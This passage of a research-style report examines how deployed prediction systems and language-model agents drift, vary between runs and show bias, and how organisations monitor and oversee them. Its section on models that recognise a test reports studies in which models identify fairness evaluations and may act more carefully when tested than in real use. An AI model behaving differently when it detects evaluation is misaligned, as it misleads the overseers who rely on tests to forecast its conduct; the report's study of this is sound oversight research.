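| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 6.25 |
| Long run | 20 | Grows without limit | 6.7 |

When ε is 0.5, each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable point, 10/(1 − ε) = 20. When ε is 1.2, each round adds more recorded thefts than the last, so retraining never reaches a stable point.

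Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ sets a minimum on how sharply the model's error rises as the weights move away from the best ones. β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the weights or the data change. For squared error in the theft example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to settle if a case fails any of the theorem's conditions.

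The theorem gives some support to the first view, because it shows that feedback can be orderly and that ordinary retraining can handle it. But an agency can rely on the theorem only if it knows ε, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that the decision-maker usually does not know how the data will respond. They tested their methods on real credit records but invented the rule for how applicants would change their behaviour, so the results do not show how strong such effects are in real lending. The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is used. This leaves out the outside changes that Montana and colleagues found, and an agency that retrains every few years will face those changes as well as feedback.

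Thresholds can also prevent predictions from settling. Suppose a clinic follows up every patient whose predicted risk of returning to hospital is at least 50%, and, for simplicity, that patients with a follow-up never return and patients without one always do. If the model predicts a low risk for everyone, everyone returns, so retraining raises the prediction to 100%. Everyone then gets a follow-up and nobody returns, so the next prediction is 0%, and the cycle repeats. No single prediction is stable, because a tiny change around 50% completely changes the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns of a similar problem when data respond abruptly to a model.

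One mathematical solution is to choose at random among several models. If half the patients in the clinic got a prediction just below 50% and the other half got one just above it, half of all the patients would return, so the predictions would be right on average. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes results showing that such stable mixtures exist much more generally. But two identical patients could then get different care, so the algorithm would lose the repeatability that people value in algorithms.

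Even a stable model may be undesirable. In the first column of the theft example, the model settles on a prediction of 20 thefts a week and the police record 20, so it would pass any check of its accuracy. But half of those records exist only because of the predictions. A commander who compared this district with one that had the same amount of theft but fewer patrols would wrongly conclude that this district had twice as much theft.

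A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one either. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of two kinds of borrower. If it predicted a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of the riskier kind and 30% of the safer kind would default. Each percentage point that a prediction moves away from 50% moves the true risk by a fifth of a point in the same direction. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% for the riskier kind and 25% for the safer kind, which match their actual default rates. A model that predicted 83% and 17% would have a lower mean squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though only 77% of the riskier kind would default. The error falls because harsher terms for riskier borrowers, and milder terms for safer ones, make their outcomes more predictable. A bank that chose the model with the lowest error on its own borrowers would therefore cause more of the riskier kind to default than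 if it used the stable model.

### When a useful warning looks like a mistake

Feedback also makes it hard to tell whether a model still works. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge.

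Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 30% would return to hospital if they had no follow-up appointment, and that an appointment halves this risk. Clinicians book one for 800 of them. 120 of these 800 patients return, as do 60 of the other 200, for a total of 180. The model's positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 30% to 18%, although its predictions were right and the clinicians used them well. An ordinary monitor would report a fault. If the hospital retrained the model on these outcomes, the new version would rate such patients as fairly low-risk. Clinicians might then stop booking appointments for them, and the share returning would rise back to 30%.

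Looking only at the 200 patients without an appointment does not solve the problem. Clinicians probably skipped the appointment for patients who looked well, so perhaps only 20% of this group would return. Among patients the model did not flag, clinicians may have booked appointments for the few who worried them. The unflagged patients without appointments would then be healthier than average, which would make the model's low-risk predictions look more reliable than they are.

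A bad prediction can also look right because it helps cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a very ill patient's risk of death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the estimate is high, the patient's death will count as a correct prediction, even if the patient would have survived with treatment. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have no reason to investigate.

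Feng and colleagues suggest that a hospital should first decide which "what if" question its monitoring has to answer. In their example, the question is how often the model's predictions would be right if every patient had a follow-up, and how often if none did. They compare three rules for raising an alarm:

- The share of correct predictions falls below a set level for patients as a whole.
- The share falls below a set level in any of several groups chosen in advance.
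- The predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk, by more than a set margin, for any type of patient.

The rule for patients as a whole is the easiest to explain, but it can miss a failure in one group if the model improves in another. The rule about extreme predictions is the most sensitive, and its alarms are the hardest to interpret because they may concern a very small group for whom the model was never accurate.

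The hospital must also choose between using ordinary records and assigning appointments at random. If it uses ordinary records, it must adjust for each patient's chance of getting an appointment. This requires much the same assumptions as Ulichney and Coston's adjustment for untested patients, including that the records contain the reasons behind clinicians' choices. Random assignment removes the need for those assumptions, but some high-risk patients then go without help that a clinician would have given them. Feng and colleagues combine the three rules with the two kinds of data and compare the six resulting procedures in simulations. They conclude that the choice of procedure matters and that a hospital should tell users how its monitor is likely to behave.

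The New Mexico results have a milder form of this problem. The courts ordered supervision for 39% of the defendants in the study, partly based on their scores. If supervision helped high-scoring defendants attend court, the score looks less accurate than it would have if nobody had been supervised. Severson and colleagues adjusted for the level of supervision and found that each extra point still reduced the odds of attending by about 25%. This adjustment cannot account for things that judges noticed but nobody recorded.

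### How strong are these effects in practice?

One could argue that these worries are overdone because most scores only advise. A judge can ignore the score, the conditions she imposes may do little, and the outcome depends mostly on other things. If a high score raises a defendant's chance of supervision by 10 percentage points, and supervision lowers the chance of a missed hearing by 10 points, then the high score lowers the risk of a missed hearing by only 1 point. In the theft example, an ε of 0.05 would raise the long-run prediction only from 10 to about 10.5.

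The evidence from courts mostly supports this reply. Research so far suggests that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, though few studies have examined how judges respond. Albright's study of bail recommendations shows that the effect can still be large in marginal cases. A small average effect also limits the good a score can do, so a court whose judges mostly ignore the score would get little of the gain found in the New York bail simulation.

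The most direct way to measure the effect of showing a risk score is to calculate it for everyone but show it to decision-makers in only a random half of cases. Among people with the same score, the difference in outcomes between the two halves is the effect of showing it. Researchers can also use the cases with hidden scores to detect outside change, since a rise or fall in their failure rate cannot come from anyone reacting to the defendant's score. The Public Safety Assessment has been evaluated in a randomised trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin.

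Detecting small effects takes very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed hearings from 20% to 15%, a court would need about 900 defendants in each half of the trial. For a fall from 20% to 19%, it would need about 25,000 in each half, more than Bernalillo County's study included in six years.

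## Are language-model systems less predictable than earlier ones?

Courts and hospitals use scores calculated from a short list of recorded facts. A language-model system reads whatever text it receives, including the applicant's own words. Some of these systems, usually called agents, also act on what they read, for example by issuing a refund or changing a booking. Most of the evidence about how decision systems behave under new conditions comes from frozen scores, and it may not apply to language-model systems.

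### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 70% and "deny" 30%, it will deny about three in ten identical applications. Operators can prevent this by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

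Even at temperature 0, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

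The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. A claimant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The rounding difference is tiny, but it can change the choice between two tokens with almost equal probabilities, and every later token depends on that choice.

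The researchers wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, their fastest version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this method. An agency that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower or more expensive processing.

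An agency that rents a model over the internet has less control, because the provider may replace the model with a new version under the same name. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats test results as evidence only about the exact configuration tested, so a change of model, instructions or tools calls for new tests, which an agency will not know to run if it is unaware of the change.

Run-to-run variation in language models' decisions ranges from slight to severe. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked several models the same yes-or-no questions three times in identical words, and the answers changed for 20 of 320 combinations of model and statement, or about 6%. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) found far more variation using the records of 1,584 households that had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. Two small language models compared the households' questionnaire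 answers in pairs and chose the household in greater need each time. The researchers combined thousands of these choices into a ranking, then repeated the process. The rank correlation between a model's first and second rankings was only 0.03 to 0.48. The city's existing points-based scores give the same ranking every time, apart from ties.

Some of this disagreement may have come from the method, because each ranking used a random 40% of the possible pairs. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. In a second experiment, mostly with larger models, the researchers asked each model about ten pairs of households, ten times per pair, and a model's answers about the same pair were fairly stable.

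A model that answers consistently in one case may still vary in another. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude, asked six times to divide a social budget for Spain, gave pensions nearly the same share each time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For Germany, the share ranged from 15% to 26%.

### Agents that attempt the same task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has the most systematic measurements of agents. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after excluding 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also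 reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed formats such as how dates were written.

The consistency score mentioned at the start of the report compares the variance in an agent's results with the largest variance possible. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the variance is p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The score is therefore

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

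An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at a task scores 0.64. With five attempts, a single failure lowers the score from 1 to 0.36.

Two agents can have the same success rate and very different scores. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time. The first always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, so it scores 1, and its operator can find those tasks and give them to a person. The second fails one time in ten on every task, so it scores 0.64, and its operator has no particular group of tasks to reassign.

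The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, taken from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The robustness scores compare an agent's success under changed conditions with its success under normal ones.

| Dimension | What the score measures | Lowest, highest |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on each attempt | 0.55, 0.87 |
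| | Same kinds of action | 0.77, 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58, 0.78 |
| | Same cost and time | 0.68, 0.81 |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail | 0.81, 1.00 |
| | Success when formats change | 0.82, 1.00 |
| | Success when instructions are reworded | 0.76, 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration of the agent's stated confidence | 0.36, 0.93 |
| | Higher confidence on tasks that succeed (AUROC) | 0.54, 0.75 |
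| | Both combined (Brier score) | 0.43, 0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67, 0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39, 0.88 |

The researchers' main finding is that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. This difference is less worrying than it seems because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so weak agents start with a fairly high reliability score and have less room to improve. The agent with 17% accuracy scored 0.80 for getting the same result each time, while one with 67% accuracy scored 0.69.

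Newer models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate much better than older models' did. But on GAIA, that confidence is no better at separating the tasks they complete from the tasks they fail, and for some of the newest models it is worse. An operator may therefore know that an agent will fail about one task in five without knowing which tasks to check. Most agents still performed well when tools broke or formats changed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a problem. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

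The three companies released new models while the researchers were revising their paper, and the researchers tested those too. All were more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. There were small improvements on τ-bench. The tracker has no results for the more capable models released since.

### Details that should not matter

A court score calculated from nine facts cannot react to a defendant's grammar, because grammar is not one of the nine. A language model receives the whole text, so anything in it can affect the decision. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approved a loan application written in flawless English but rejected a version with the same financial details and frequent grammatical errors. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the credit score was too low, and the published extract of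 its explanation does not mention grammar. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it shows why a supervisor who reads only the stated reasons could miss the problem.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in medicine. They collected 6,232 descriptions of patients, many of them rewritten to change the patient's gender or tone. Physicians and five older language models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the researchers made the patient's language more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

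Because a rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' advice was stable. MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on the original descriptions, lost only 1.3 points, so a hospital that chose the most accurate model would not necessarily get the steadiest one.

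*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Each model received each application twice, once with the original neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's income relative to the area and its percentage of minority residents.

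One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, denied 54.7% of applications when they appeared to come from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white ones. Mistral-7B's decisions barely differed, but when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, which would give the applicant more to fix before reapplying. The disparity appeared even though the researchers ran all four models at temperature 0 and describe the outputs as deterministic. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably remove the disparity, and some anti-bias instructions made it worse.

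Real lenders had denied all of these applications, so the gap could be different among typical applicants. Even so, a lender could hardly have predicted from general descriptions of these models that one would react so strongly and another barely at all.

In hiring studies, the results depend heavily on which detail researchers change. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five older models estimated a salary for each version, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. At a salary of $60,000, a 2.82% gap is about $1,700 a year.

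The male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés and four models, the male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in a job advert could lead models to favour non-white candidates, while wording about "cultural fit" could disadvantage them. An employer that rewrote its adverts could therefore change how its software ranked the same people.

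The best evidence on the other side comes from newer models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the requests concerned job applications, credit files and emergency patients, with names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

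Rewording the instructions changed the ratings of Black applicants relative to white ones by 0.02 points or less, after the researchers corrected for differences in application quality. The uncorrected figure was a drop of about 0.3 points, because the Black names in this part of the experiment had appeared on weaker applications. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

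These results are encouraging, but they do not show that each decision would stay the same, because the researchers compared group averages, which can stay level while individual ratings change. They also could not rule out small penalties in the lending and medical rankings. Names are also only one cue to a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, based on 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. A model that ignores names might still react to a neighbourhood or a way of writing.

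### Forecasting success from what a task demands

Some researchers think language models seem unpredictable mainly because people measure them badly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that nobody can tell from an average score of 79.8% on a mathematics test which questions a model will get right. They propose rating what each question demands and comparing that with what the model can do.

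They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Unusualness matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question. The amount of work matters because each extra step adds another chance of error. A model that gets 98% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 82% of the time.

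A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales. The researchers then measured how the success rate of each of 15 models changed as the demands rose, which gave each model a profile of abilities. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

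To make more precise forecasts, the researchers trained a separate program to predict success from the ratings. It did better than programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. It forecasts success on each new question, whereas the methods for conventional models mostly forecast average accuracy on a new population. This is good evidence that researchers can, at least sometimes, foresee how a language model will handle an unfamiliar task.

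The method would be less useful for many decisions about people, because it needs questions with agreed answers, and there may be no agreed answer to which of two homeless households should get a flat. It also forecasts the same result for any two cases that make the same demands. Changing the neighbourhood in a mortgage application does not make it harder to assess, so the ratings would not show that Llama-3.1-8B would treat the two versions differently.

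### Models that recognise a test

All of these forecasts assume that a system behaves in use as it did in the test. A frozen risk score meets this assumption because it gives the same output for the same inputs, whether the defendant is real or invented. A language model may answer differently if it detects clues that a case is artificial.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the purpose had been. When a request contained four identical applications under different names, the models chose "a test of fairness" from a list of options every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they described the request as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranks may be a sensible response to equal applications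 rather than a reaction to being tested.

Varying the candidates' quality as well helped disguise the test. When asked to describe the request in their own words, the models then called it a fairness test only 2% of the time. When given a list of options, they chose "a test of fairness" 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for similar requests that did not compare groups. Offering that answer evidently prompts models to choose it, so estimates of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on how researchers ask.

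Vohra and Ravikiran cite Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. They also cite a study by Lukk (2026) of how models distribute charitable aid, in which the differences between groups were several times larger when the test was disguised. This result is consistent with models taking more care when they recognise a test, but it does not prove that recognition was the cause. Vohra and Ravikiran's own experiment could not settle the question, because the models ranked identical applications equally every time.

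If a model behaves differently in cases it classifies as tests, the error in the forecast could be large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 5% of the others. If it classifies 90% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests, its violation rate will be 1.4% in testing and 4.6% in use, more than three times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 1.4% figure more precise. Testing with unaltered real cases from the past should reduce the problem, because they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

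### A difference of kind or degree?

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that generative models need a kind of checking that earlier systems did not. Older expert systems displayed the rules they applied, whereas a language model can give a correct answer with reasoning that is invalid or has little to do with how it reached that answer. This is a loss compared with a fixed program, but less of one compared with the neural networks that hospitals already use for X-rays, which usually give no reasons. The review also argues that established methods, such as defining failures in advance and monitoring systems in use, still apply to language models with some changes.

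Most of the other differences seem to be differences of degree. Skin cancer models reacted to ink marks, and kidney models to the hour of a blood test, long before language models were used to judge mortgages. Copies of an image classifier trained from different random seeds disagreed on half of the pictures in an unfamiliar set. Run-to-run variation is newer, but engineers know how to remove much of it. Agents also have more opportunities to go wrong because they work in steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time.

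A language model's ability to recognise when it is being tested comes closer to a difference in kind, because it weakens testing, the main tool people have for forecasting how a system will behave. The lack of a fixed list of inputs also comes closer to a difference in kind. The developers of a court score can check the effect of each of its nine inputs, but nobody can list everything that a language model might react to in a letter. An operator can shorten the list by removing details before the model reads the file, which is safer than telling the model to ignore them. For example, a lender could delete the neighbourhood from a mortgage application, and the model would then work from much the same facts as an ordinary credit score. But the lender would also give up some of the benefit of using a language model, which can take account of circumstances that no form covers.

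## What each view implies for deployment and oversight

People who consider algorithms dependable want staff to follow them consistently and override them rarely. People who think learned models behave unpredictably want stress tests before a gradual release that limits the damage from surprises. Those who fear rigid rules want officials to have discretion and claimants to get a hearing before they lose anything. These aims partly conflict. An official who is free to depart from a score brings back some of the noise it removed, and holding a hearing before every decision removes much of the algorithm's speed advantage.

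### When overrides help

Whether overrides improve decisions depends on who is right when the person and the system disagree. Suppose staff override a share d of a system's yes-or-no decisions, and are right in a share q of the cases they override. Accuracy then changes by

d × (2q − 1).

If a formula is right 73% of the time and clinicians override 10% of its decisions, accuracy falls to 71% when 40% of the overrides are right and rises to 75% when 60% are. A change in conditions can raise that share from below 50% to above it, because the formula makes more mistakes and staff may be able to see why. A policy of limiting overrides could therefore be sensible in a system's first year but harmful in its third.

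An organisation can estimate q by recording each override and later checking which decision was right. This works only where the outcome is visible whichever decision the staff made, so it can't be used for defendants whom a judge has jailed.

### A sequence for deployment

An organisation that deploys a system can follow a series of steps, each suited to different kinds of change.

| Step | What it can catch or correct | What it can miss |
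|---|---|---|
| Define the intended population | Covariate shift, if some types of people are missing from the training data | Anything that changes later |
| Validate on local cases | Any difference from the developer's data, including concept shift | Anything that changes later |
| Run silently on live data | Missing, late or differently coded inputs | How staff will react to the output |
| Set a local threshold | Too many or too few alerts after covariate or label shift | Poor ranking |
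| Monitor inputs | Covariate shift, recording faults and some label shift | Concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged |
| Monitor outcomes | All kinds, including concept shift | Small changes, for a long time |
| Recalibrate or retrain | Wrong probabilities; retraining can also improve ranking | Faults in the new data or outcomes |
| Stop or fall back | Harm from a change that nobody can yet explain | Harm already done |

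*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats a claim of reliability as valid only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions, and gives evidence, so describing the population is not enough. A hospital might write that its sepsis model is for adults on ordinary wards, that missing more than 40% of cases counts as failure, and that the evidence comes from last year's patients. If a manager later wants to use the model in intensive care, staff can see that the evidence does not cover that use.

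Local validation often needs more records than people expect, because the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 records contain about 20 cases, and an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 cases, or more than 18,000 patients.

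Running a model silently means calculating scores on live data without showing them to anyone, as the Boston hospitals did with the second sepsis model. Testing on old records instead can mislead, since they may include laboratory results that arrived hours after the model would have needed them. Silent running also prevents the scores from changing the outcomes they predict. But it cannot show whether nurses will act on the alerts, so a hospital might next turn the alerts on in one ward and compare it with the others.

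Recalibration is the cheapest repair. A common method leaves the model alone and adjusts its output:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where a and b come from recent patients with known outcomes. The constant a corrects risks that are all too high or too low, and b corrects predictions that are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 82% and a risk of 10% becomes 18%. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order. Recalibration therefore cannot help if the model has begun to rank people badly, as the Chicago arrest models did to some extent. That calls for retraining.

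Stopping an algorithm is easier if the organisation has decided in advance what would justify it and has kept an alternative, such as caseworkers who still know the rules. The alternative can also be used for individual cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person.

### Warnings before outcomes arrive

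Detecting a small concept shift from outcomes can take thousands of cases, so a warning based only on the model's inputs would be valuable. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their neural network predicted each day whether a patient on a general medical ward would die in hospital within two weeks. They simulated its deployment on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

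Their detector builds on Lipton and colleagues' method for finding label shift. The researchers ran old and new patients' data through a model and used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of outputs differed by more than chance would explain. Comparing outputs is much simpler than comparing all 91 inputs. To follow changes over time, they repeated the test on a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

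The results show why it helps to look for shifts that affect the model instead of counting every change. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for blood clots. The researchers detected both shifts, which reduced the model's performance for some patients. After the change in heart failure tests, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. Two other hospitals upgraded a different heart test to a more sensitive version, and the researchers found no shift. An alarm for every change of laboratory equipment would have wasted people's time there.

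Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones. More data did not always help, since a model fine-tuned on increasing numbers of community patients got steadily worse at academic hospitals.

The researchers found no significant shift for the Covid-19 period as a whole, but they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, using a 14-day window. They then compared a locked model with one they updated when they detected a shift. The updated model did better during the pandemic, and updating after a detected shift beat updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data. Training for longer made the model lose some of what it had learned from earlier patients.

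The size of the gain is doubtful. The paper reports an AUROC improvement of 0.44 over the locked model. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. The study's average gains from training across hospitals were 0.04 to 0.05, so 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also seem to have chosen the update settings using the same 18 months on which they measured the improvement, which would make the improvement look larger.

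The researchers could detect a shift without outcome data, but they had to know who had died to update the model. The detector also misses changes in outcomes when the inputs stay the same, as does the agreement method for image classifiers.

### Different people or broken records?

An alarm about a change in inputs does not show whether the people have changed or a fault has altered their records. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining may suit a new population but a broken data feed needs repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be losing interest, or a fault may have replaced their listening figures with zeros.

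They simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What really happened | Assuming no change | Assuming the people changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
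| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An analyst who assumed the wrong cause would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

The method handles both causes at once. It takes old cases with known outcomes and reproduces the current fault in them, for instance by deleting ages at the rate they now go missing. It then reweights the cases to match today's population, using only fields the fault has not affected. Running the model on these cases estimates its current performance. Running it again with one fault undone shows how much fixing that fault would improve performance.

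Suppose a hospital model is correct for 85% of past patients, but only 70% without a blood test result in their records. If that result now arrives too late for 40% of patients, the model's estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%. If the hospital also sees a larger share of patients who are harder to predict, reweighting the past patients to match would lower the estimate further.

In twelve datasets from the TableShift benchmark, with simulated missing data, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The error was 3.4 points when assuming no change and 2.6 points with reweighting alone. The method also helped to rank repairs. In a twelve-week demonstration with five planted faults, the most conspicuous fault removed profile data for many subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little, and less than correcting a wrong payment code.

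The method's estimate missed a sharp drop in performance in the demonstration's eighth week. The drop came as the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled, and the planted faults had not caused it. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, though identifying them is often the hard part. Nobody has yet tried the method in live use. It still looks promising for hospitals, where missing and late data can give an early warning of a model's decline.

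### Who does the monitoring

These methods are useful only if somebody has the job of applying them. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists, about half of them in clinical informatics. Nearly all talked about models getting worse or having faults, and most could describe specific failures. Yet the researchers found no well-funded, structured maintenance programme, even at large academic hospitals.

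One chief medical informatics officer recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had begun by aiming to check its models once a year. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The institution found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum". Doctors, developers and IT departments all deal with a model, but maintaining it is nobody's particular job. Hospitals also have reasons not to look for problems. They gain more prestige from new tools than from maintaining old ones, and they may avoid liability for harm they never knew about.

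The interviewees came from personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. All of them did some academic research, and hospitals without researchers may well do less to check their algorithms. The findings weaken the argument that an algorithm's errors are easy to find and fix, because many organisations have no auditor to find them.

### People as a safeguard

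Many policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm.

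A later experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested whether clinicians notice when a system is failing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Even when the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the biased model were highlighted, which should have helped to expose the fault, accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without help.

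If these figures held in a real hospital, clinicians would stop benefiting from the predictions once the model was biased for about one patient in five. The experiment used an online survey, so the clinicians could not examine a patient or ask a colleague. On a real ward they might catch more mistakes, or fewer if they were busy.

This is evidence against relying on a reviewer who sees the system's answer first. It is weaker evidence against appeals, because the person affected often has information that the reviewer and the system lack. A mother who never boarded the flight knows the travel record is wrong. But if she can appeal only after her payments have stopped, the appeal does not prevent the harm.

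### The British benefits department

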